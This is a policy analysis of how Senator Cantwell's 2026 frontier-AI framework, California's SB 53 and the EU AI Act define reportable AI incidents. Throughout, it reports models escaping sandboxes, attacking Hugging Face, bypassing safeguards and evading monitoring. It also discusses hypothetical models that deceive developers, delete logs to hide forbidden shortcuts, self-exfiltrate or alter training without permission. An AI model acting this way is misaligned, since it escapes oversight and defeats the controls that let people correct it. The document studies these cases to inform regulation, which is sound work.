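# Reporting serious AI failures: Senator Cantwell's October 2026 framework compared with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

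## Cantwell's framework and the two laws it is compared with

Incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system has failed or caused harm. Two laws already require it of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. On 7 October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal reporting duty as part of a wider framework for governing frontier AI. The framework is a set of six principles, with no legislative text. Cantwell says developers should report "serious failures", a term not defined in law.

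### Incident reporting

Aviation has worked this way for decades. US rules require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, immediately after an accident or any of several listed events that may have hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The Board can then look for the cause, and other operators can fix the same fault in their own aircraft. A fire that the crew puts out is a near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Operators must report it because a similar fire could cause that harm on another flight.

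People who want AI failures reported have two purposes, warning and learning, which call for somewhat different rules. The California legislature stressed warning. In the findings that open SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the enacted text, it wrote that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. The research organisation GovAI puts more weight on learning. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that thorough investigations are essential for understanding why and how AI systems misbehave. A government that only wants warning can limit reporting to events that endanger people now, but if it wants the industry to learn, it also needs reports of near misses, which reveal the same faults and are usually more common.

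In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) adds the more political reason that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from a shared factual record.

Companies can report without a law, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it told the US government about unintended actions its models had taken during testing. But the California legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across all developers. GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already require reports, yet the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached. It infers that the existing rules have important gaps. This inference is uncertain because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so the state could have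 a report of an incident without the public knowing.

### The six principles

Cantwell represents Washington State and chaired the Commerce Committee before becoming its ranking member, the title for the leader of a committee's minority party. The six principles, as they appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), are in outline:

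1. Clear and enforceable federal safety standards, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write and regularly update.
2. Continuous testing by government and independent experts, with an independent audit before a developer may release a covered model.
3. Transparency and accountability, through disclosure, oversight and consequences.
4. Partnerships between government and industry for the public good.
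5. Protections for children, support for workers, and human oversight of AI in consequential decisions.
6. International cooperation, led by the United States, on common safety and security standards.

The reporting demand appears to belong to the third principle, judging by that principle's title and by Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The article places incident reports under disclosure, alongside a duty to tell the public about a model's potential risks and how the developer mitigates them. Cantwell's one-sentence summary, which calls for "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures", also supports this reading because it follows the order of the first three principles.

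The first principle matters for reporting too, because it names the dangers Cantwell has in mind. NIST's standards would have to address AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; automated improvement; and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. SB 53's findings, a year earlier, already mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not name automated improvement or escapes from testing.

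Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write NIST's AI standards centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards for companies. In her October framework, she calls for standards that the government can enforce. Roll Call contrasts this with the position of the White House and some congressional Republicans, who prefer voluntary standards and self-regulation.

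Cantwell has left turning the principles into law for later. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call anonymously that the framework could develop into more than one bill and that the aim was bipartisan legislation. A bill will have to settle whom it covers. The framework directs its standards at AI systems "that could cause catastrophic harm", which a company cannot easily check before it starts to train a model. California and the EU both rely instead on the amount of computing used in training.

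### Whom SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The legislature had passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, reports that the most demanding bills in other states also failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Cantwell's audit before release would go well beyond SB 53, which requires a large developer to explain its approach to using outside assessors.

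The act sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can do a wide range of tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

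A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing on it. A company can therefore come under the act while its model is still in training. A company that adapts another firm's frontier model with a little extra computing does not become a frontier developer, because it has used far fewer than 10^26 operations itself.

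Under the second threshold, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage), and only they must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

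The revenue threshold does not apply to incident reporting, however. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", the act's term for a reportable event. A start-up with no revenue that carried out a training run of 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to the state but would not have to publish a framework.

Developers whose models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations do not have to report incidents, though the act encourages them to. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training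 that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The drafters of any federal bill based on Cantwell's framework would face both questions.

### The two reporting tracks of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, wherever it is based. A Californian developer that sells in Europe may therefore have to report under both the Act and SB 53.

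The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as lifts.

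*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains why the EU defines high-risk applications by use and general-purpose models by computing power and capability. A high-risk application creates danger through a particular deployment, whereas a general-purpose model's underlying capabilities can pose a threat whatever its maker intended it for.

Article 51, as the EU adopted it in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category. The developer's revenue is not a criterion. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would presumptively fall under Article 55, but its developer would have no obligations under SB 53.

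According to the law firm Cooley, the obligations for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The date for Article 73 is less clear. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated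 products of Annex I.

On paper, the postponement does not change when Article 73 applies. The new dates cover only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general application date of 2 August 2026.

In practice, the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 will apply to almost nobody until December 2027. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so the EU has postponed the classification too. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply, unless they significantly change the design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the amendments became final, also counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties that the EU was about to delay.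 A regulator could insist that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it would struggle to name a system the article covers, so for now the European counterpart to SB 53 is Article 55.

### Legal standing

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state without any national law to put it into effect. Only the EU's legislature can change it, as it did in July 2026. The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the Act. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", although providers may rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate.

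SB 53 is a state law that has bound frontier developers since January 2026. Congress could override (or "preempt") it by passing a federal law on the same matter. Roll Call reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants any federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules.

Cantwell's framework is a political proposal and does not require anyone to report anything. It would become law only if both houses of Congress passed it as a bill and the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto. Her position improved on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses. Roll Call had written before the election that a Democratic Senate could return her to the committee's chair. OPB's *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026) cautions that it was unclear who would get which post, and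 that President Trump's veto could leave the new majority with few legislative achievements. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has said he is working on his own AI bill. As of October, Cantwell was not involved in negotiating it.

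## What the framework says developers should report, and to whom

Cantwell's framework would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and disclose risks to the public, according to Roll Call. The incidents, which Cantwell calls "serious failures", include "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which the article explains as an AI model developing itself or other models without human instruction.

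Roll Call does not specify which authority would receive the incident reports, when they would be due, or how much harm would make an incident reportable. Other coverage is more general. *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) describes new rules on safety, testing and disclosure. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) lists "developer accountability" alongside mandatory standards and independent testing.

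### The wording of the demand

Developers should disclose risks to the public. Roll Call says only that they should "report" incidents, so those reports could go to a federal agency, the public or both. The third principle's title joins disclosure to "Oversight and Consequences", and overseeing a developer requires knowing what went wrong there. Cantwell therefore probably intends the incident reports to go to the government, whether or not the public can also read them.

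"Serious failure" and "safety incident" may not cover the same events, because "failure" implies that something did not work as its maker intended. If a criminal used a chatbot to write convincing emails to hospital staff and stole a password that way, many people would call that a safety incident. But the developer could argue that nothing failed, since people use the product to write emails. An agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage has plainly failed, but people could dispute whether the failure was serious.

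Roll Call gives one example of what developers would have to report, unsafe recursive self-improvement, and it is limited in two ways. First, as Roll Call explains it, the model must be acting without human instruction. If an engineer tells a model to write the training code for its successor, the developer would have nothing to report, however capable the successor turned out to be. If a model with an unrelated task started to alter the next model's training, the developer would have to report it. Second, the self-improvement must be "unsafe". Roll Call does not define the word, but the framework's passage on standards asks for closer review of systems "capable of self-improvement that may bypass safety controls". If "unsafe" means the same thing, a developer would have to ask whether its controls still worked, and a large jump in ability would not be reportable by itself.

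### Dangers to guard against and events to report

The first principle has a longer list, which covers the dangers that NIST's standards would have to address, from cyberattacks and biological threats to agents that escape testing. One item, "automated improvement", corresponds closely to Roll Call's example. But Cantwell wrote the list to guide NIST's standards, not to define which failures developers should report, and some of the items are not events.

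A model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if nobody has asked it to. Its developer would discover this in a test, and the result would belong in a risk disclosure or an audit. The developer would have no incident to report until someone obtained that help or a safeguard against it failed. An agent's escape, by contrast, happens at a particular time and leaves traces in a log.

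The list also omits some serious failures. It does not mention theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although the developer could not control how a thief used the copy. It also leaves out harm to children and bad automated decisions about people, which Cantwell treats under her fifth principle. The Senate Commerce Committee describes the whole framework as a response to "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", and the phrase "serious failures" is broad enough that a drafter could limit the reporting duty to catastrophic risks or extend it to harms such as a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm.

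### What a bill would have to settle

Defining the reportable event may take longer than passing the law. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, but left CISA to define by regulation which incidents count. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a governance blueprint from OpenAI, points out that four years later there was still no settled definition. The institute expects similar trouble with the blueprint's term "critical safety incident". It adds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities.

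The same criticism applies to Cantwell's framework, which also leaves the technical detail for a standards agency to write later. The criticism is weaker for events that developers can observe directly. Measuring whether a model could escape requires an agreed test, but a developer can establish that an agent did escape by checking which computers it reached. A bill could therefore list a few observable events immediately and leave the harder categories to NIST.

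Cantwell has since signed a letter whose wording could be a starting point for defining a reportable event. On 13 October, she and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the White House asking for standards on the security of the environments where companies develop, train, test and internally use AI. The relevant passage, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, covers agents that escape testing environments, gain unauthorised access to outside systems, or take actions "beyond their intended permissions". Without a threshold of seriousness, the last phrase would be far too broad as a definition, because it would include an agent that edits two files when it has permission to edit only one.

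In the same letter (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, 2026), the senators write that companies and security researchers are examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped sandboxes (closed-off computing environments for testing), bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or did something else unexpected. Many of these cases may prove trivial. Still, if 20,000 were reportable and an official spent one hour on each, reviewing them would take ten people a year. A high reporting threshold would spare the agency this work but would also exclude most near misses from the reports. A bill could require prompt reports of the worst cases and a periodic count of the rest.

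NIST is the obvious recipient, since it would write the standards and its staff would understand the reports. But it publishes standards and measurements rather than regulating companies, and it has no tradition of investigating or fining them. Congress would have to give NIST new powers or send the reports to an agency that already has them.

It could also divide the reports by subject. The Democratic committee aide who spoke to Roll Call divided testing this way, saying that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third-party testers might be suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The aide's reasoning suggests that one agency may lack the expertise to handle every report, although outside testers could not replace a government recipient.

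A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point. According to Johnson, the senators argue that many escapes and breaches may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff detecting them. If the deadline ran from the event, a developer could break the law before it knew there was anything to report. Running it from discovery would give a developer with poor monitoring longer to report than a careful one, and a developer that never discovered the event would never have to report it. A bill could address this by also requiring developers to monitor their models. Self-improvement is also gradual, so a developer might not be able to say on which day it became unsafe.

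Confidentiality also limits what outside investigators can report. Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to Johnson, such researchers may publicise some findings, including those on potentially catastrophic risks to humanity, but nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing other parts of their work. If a bill required only developers to report, an evaluator who thought a developer had left something out might be unable to tell the government. Congress could override such agreements for reports to an agency while still protecting trade secrets from publication.

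The aide said the enforcement mechanism would have to emerge "as we turn this into a bill" and as other partners joined. It could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Criminal penalties would be more appropriate for a developer that hides an incident than for one that misjudges how serious it was. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, so a bill would mainly need to address developers that fail to report or report late.

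Fines would have to be large to matter to the biggest developers. One House bill, the Frontier Act, would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If late reporting counted as a violation, a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million.

If the framework becomes more than one bill, as the aide suggested, the reporting duty could have a better chance of passing. Modest bills have fared better than demanding ones in the states, and reporting incidents is much less demanding for a developer than an independent audit before each release. But a reporting bill passed by itself would have no NIST standards to rely on and would need its own definition of a serious failure.

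### How Cantwell came to the demand

Cantwell worked on AI legislation for years before she proposed a reporting duty. In 2020 she and Todd Young sponsored the FUTURE of AI Act, which created a panel of outside experts to advise the government. Their next bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have authorised the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it while Cantwell was chair (*Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*), but it did not become law.

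Young and Cantwell introduced a new version on 26 February 2026, after the Commerce Department had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presents the bill as reflecting priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The bill would provide for the centre's voluntary standards, set up testbeds with the national laboratories, offer prizes for research and release public datasets.

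Young's office lists no duty to report incidents. The closest provision concerns voluntary standards for "transparency documentation", which would help a company describe its system to customers.

By the summer Cantwell wanted more than voluntary standards. At a subcommittee hearing on AI and telecommunications, which the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026) dates to 30 July, she objected to proposals that would let developers certify their own safety. She cited OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

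Cantwell asked Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, what the government should do. Ramzanali recommended strengthening critical infrastructure against attack and testing models before deployment, with help from government biologists and nuclear weapons experts. Both rejected self-certification. The remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* are about testing. Cantwell does not ask for a duty to report there, even though she was relying on a company's own disclosure.

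In September, Cantwell was still focused on testing, saying that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing of frontier models (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'*). Three weeks later, her framework covered reporting as well as standards and testing.

The summer's incidents probably explain the addition. Roll Call describes the framework as an evolution of Cantwell's earlier work at a time when safety concerns had grown sharply. Testing alone also would not have been enough. The model that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox, so an audit before release could have come too late. Standards for secure test environments might prevent some escapes, and the government would learn from incident reports about those that happened anyway.

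### After the framework

The committee presented the six principles as a guide for both executive and legislative action, and Cantwell approached the executive branch first. She and Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force, and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Rounds is a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

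The senators asked for more money and expertise for the centre at NIST, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. They wanted it to test models for serious national security risks alongside the Department of Energy and the national laboratories, and universities and other qualified outsiders to test models too. Johnson notes that AI companies and a few auditors they choose currently do almost all of this testing.

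The senators summarized the national response they wanted as "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", which does not include reporting. Rounds's signature is therefore evidence of some Republican support for federal standards against agents escaping, but it does not show that he would vote for a reporting duty. The senators may have left reporting out because their letter was a request to officials, and a duty with penalties for private companies would normally need an act of Congress.

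Hoefer writes that the White House task force had already told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and had put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The administration also says it has reached an agreement on safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It has not published the text, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies have promised to report anything.

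Cantwell appears not to have introduced a bill based on the framework by early December. Introducing one now would serve little purpose, because every bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Future of AI Innovation Act would also lapse, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it yet again.

The election matters mainly because it determines who chairs the committee and so decides which bills it considers. Cantwell is the natural candidate for the post when the new majority takes over in January. Committee approval is only an early step, as the fate of her earlier bill shows. Most legislation also needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a reporting bill would need Republican votes to reach the president.

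Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair, has left some room for agreement. Roll Call reports that he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, an idea closer to Cantwell's third-party audits than to self-certification.

Some pressure for legislation comes from industry. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hopes it will pay more attention to consumer protection. Before the election, Cantwell was already betting on such calls from parts of the industry, and on growing public anxiety, according to *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026), a Seattle Times report in The Daily Chronicle. Support for safety standards, which apply to every developer, may not extend to incident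 reports, because each report exposes one company's failures.

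## Which failures count as reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of event, most of which are reportable only if they cause harm, while the EU AI Act lists four kinds of harm and covers almost any AI incident that leads to one of them. Cantwell's framework could define "serious failures" either way, but her one example, unsafe recursive self-improvement, doesn't fit either method very well.

### California's critical safety incident

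SB 53 requires a report if any one of four triggers is met. One of them, in the text that AGORA reproduces, covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorised changes to them, and their exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A single minor injury is enough. But stealing weights does not injure anyone by itself. Somebody has to use the copy to do harm, perhaps a year later in another country, and the developer has to hear of the harm and trace it to the theft. Until then, the developer can know that a foreign government has its model without having to send California an incident report.

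Loss of control must also be reported, again only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define the term, but an agent that ignores an order to stop and changes a patient's drug dose would fit any ordinary meaning of it. If a nurse notices the new dose before giving the drug, the developer does not have to report the loss of control, because it injured no one.

The deception trigger is the only one that requires no harm at all. It has four conditions:

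- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. Deceiving a customer does not count.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Developers do not have to report deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. This exemption is fairly narrow because it does not cover other kinds of tests. If a model falsified its logs during a test of hacking ability, for example, the incident could still be reportable.

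The condition about catastrophic risk is much harder to apply. Suppose a model working on an ordinary coding task takes a forbidden shortcut and deletes the log entry that would have revealed it. The model has deceived its developer and defeated the monitoring. The company's safety staff might say that the same behaviour would be very dangerous in a more capable model, while its lawyers might say that a deleted log entry is far from a catastrophe. The act gives no baseline for the increase in risk and no method of measuring it. LawAI, a legal research institute that examines the European rules in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, has also recommended amendments to SB 53 and argues that developers cannot make this judgement with confidence.

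The remaining trigger is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. SB 53 sets the size of a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. So this trigger does not strictly require death or injury, because property damage can be enough. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, the model must contribute materially to the harm, and the incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

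- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude losses that reach the threshold only when several incidents are added together. If a model helped 1,000 criminals steal $2 million each in unconnected thefts, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold. The thefts would probably also fail the conduct test, since a human directed each one.

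The act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially to the harm.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroying data worth more than $1 billion could reach the threshold. Lost equity value does not count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so a fall in a company's share price could not reach it.

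LawAI reads the trigger as covering only harm above these thresholds, which is the natural reading, though the wording leaves some room for another. If a terrorist used a model's help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands but killed ten, a prosecutor could argue that the catastrophic risk had materialised and that the ten deaths were the resulting harm. A developer in that position would be unwise to decide against reporting just because the death toll was below the threshold.

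The legislature decided late in the process to focus on actual harm. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another analysis, from the California State Assembly, shows that an earlier version defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legislature therefore narrowed the list of incidents but lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths. The narrowing probably matters more, because any theft of model weights would be reportable without the injury requirement, whereas very few events kill between 50 and 100 people.

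Requiring an injury or death before a failure is reportable makes the rule easier to apply, because a developer, a regulator and a court can usually agree on whether someone died. It also spares the state from reading reports about harmless malfunctions. But the legislature wanted warning of emerging dangers, and reports made only after someone is hurt provide little.

### The EU's serious incident

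Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or its management
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
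- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no numerical threshold, and one death is enough to make a failure reportable, whatever the AI system was doing at the time. According to CSIS's comparison, every current US state bill sets its catastrophic threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths or about $1 billion in damage, and the EU covers a wider set of harms than any of these bills.

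DLA Piper notes that the AI Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this. One example is the requirement that a disruption of critical infrastructure be both serious and irreversible. Read literally, this excludes a fault that blacks out a city overnight if engineers restore the power by morning. The fault would qualify under another heading if a patient on a home ventilator died during the blackout.

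Harm to fundamental rights has no counterpart in SB 53. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications could breach EU equality law without injuring anyone or damaging any property. Unlike the other items on the list, this one omits the word "serious", so read literally it covers any infringement. LawAI assumes that an infringement must still be sufficiently serious to count. That seems sensible, because otherwise a single unfair rejection of a job applicant would be a serious incident.

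The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the best available guide to which harms to property and the environment are reportable. It concerns high-risk systems, so it helps with general-purpose models only by analogy. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, under the guidance, the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. For the environment, the guidance refers to existing directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. A chemical spill that a company cleans up within a week might therefore not be reportable.

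According to LawAI, "property" in the EU AI Act appears to mean physical objects, at least where the Act deals with AI systems. This is one of the few points on which California's wording is broader. An agent that permanently erased a company's records would damage intangible property under SB 53, though the loss would have to exceed $1 billion to count. Under the EU definition, the same loss might not be harm to property.

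The words "directly or indirectly" extend the definition to harm that occurs through somebody else's decision. If a surgical robot cuts an artery and the patient dies, the system has directly led to the death. If software that reads scans misses a tumour, a doctor relies on it and the patient dies untreated, the system has indirectly led to the death. The provider must still report the second death, even though the doctor made the final decision.

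The phrase still requires a causal connection. Taylor Wessing explains that a provider's duty to report under the draft guidance begins once it has established a causal link between its system and a potentially serious incident, or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. A victim's use of the product does not trigger the duty by itself.

SB 53 uses several terms for causation, including "results in" for model weights, "causing" for loss of control, and "materially contribute" for catastrophic risk. None of these terms rules out a causal chain that runs through another person, but the EU's "indirectly" gives regulators a clearer basis for following a long chain.

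The EU definition also fits general-purpose models poorly, because it refers only to AI systems. The Act treats a model as a component and a system as a product built around it. According to LawAI, EU lawmakers first wrote rules for systems with a specific purpose and added the section on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They did not adapt the definition of a serious incident, so Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable models to report harms that the drafters chose with products like recruitment software in mind.

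### What the Code of Practice adds

The most important addition is the serious cybersecurity breach. Providers that sign the Code of Practice agree to report such a breach if their model's direct or indirect involvement led to it. The Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which apply whether or not a provider has signed. LawAI quotes the guidelines as covering serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks".

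Exfiltration of parameters means someone copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. In self-exfiltration, the model copies itself out. The European documents make both reportable even if nobody is injured, so they cover the largest gap in California's weights trigger.

It is less certain whether they also cover a model that attacks someone else's computers, because the phrase "related to the model" could mean only attacks on the model. LawAI argues for the wider reading because the inclusion of self-exfiltration already means that a model can be the one committing the breach, and because the Code lists cyberattacks by a model among the systemic risks a provider must manage. The argument is persuasive, especially since the test under the Code is whether the model's involvement led to the breach. However, the drafters could easily have stated explicitly that attacks by a model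 count.

According to LawAI, neither document settles what makes a breach serious. A model that guesses the password of an empty test server has breached a computer's security, but the breach is too minor to warrant the AI Office's attention. With no set standard, LawAI has to look for signs of seriousness in details of the attack on Hugging Face, such as the number of agents involved and the controls they circumvented.

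The Code's systemic risks also include loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A provider must assess and reduce these risks, but the addition to the reporting duty concerns cybersecurity. LawAI would like providers to report whenever one of the other risks materialises or increases significantly, and it considers it unclear whether near misses must be reported. If an agent escaped from its test environment and then did nothing, a provider could argue that no serious breach had occurred.

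The additions also have less legal force than the definition they supplement. The Code is voluntary, and the guidelines state how the Commission reads the Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) also stresses that the guidance does not bind companies. Because the Commission is the sole enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, a provider that ignored its reading would be taking a risk. But only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation, and a provider could argue before them that the legislature listed four harms and that a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. LawAI answers that EU courts also consider a provision's purpose and context, and that the duty exists to keep regulators informed about systemic risks.

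### Finding an event in recursive self-improvement

Cantwell's example, recursive self-improvement, is harder to date than a death or a theft because it is a process, and people disagree about when it begins. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as AI accelerating AI development and reports early signs in today's systems. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, uses the term only for AI that fully automates AI research and development.

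Under OpenAI's meaning, a developer whose engineers use a coding assistant is arguably already in the process, and a duty to report it would have every company reporting every day. Under Carnegie's meaning, a company would report only when people no longer had any part in the research, which may be too late to be useful. Roll Call's explanation, which depends on the absence of human instruction, falls between the two. But an instruction can be very broad. If an engineer tells an agent to "make the next model better" and leaves for the weekend, everything the agent does until Monday is covered by that instruction.

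The word "unsafe" also leaves unclear which failures are reportable. A developer can look for evidence that a model bypassed its safety controls, but if "unsafe" means that the resulting model would be dangerous, the developer has to predict the abilities of a model it has not finished training.

Specialists are still working on the distinction. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Jackson is a member of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, whose page says there is broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

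A bill could avoid much of this by naming events within the process instead of the process itself. Some candidates are:

- A model changes its own weights, or another model's training data or code, without permission.
- A model starts a training run that nobody approved.
- A model disables or gets round a check on AI development, such as a required human review.

A developer with good logs could date each of these, and an outside investigator could check the date. None of them requires measuring how capable the model has become. Their main weakness is that they all depend on whether the model had permission. A company could authorise every step its models take and still reach a point where no employee understands how the next model came to be, which might be the most worrying form of self-improvement.

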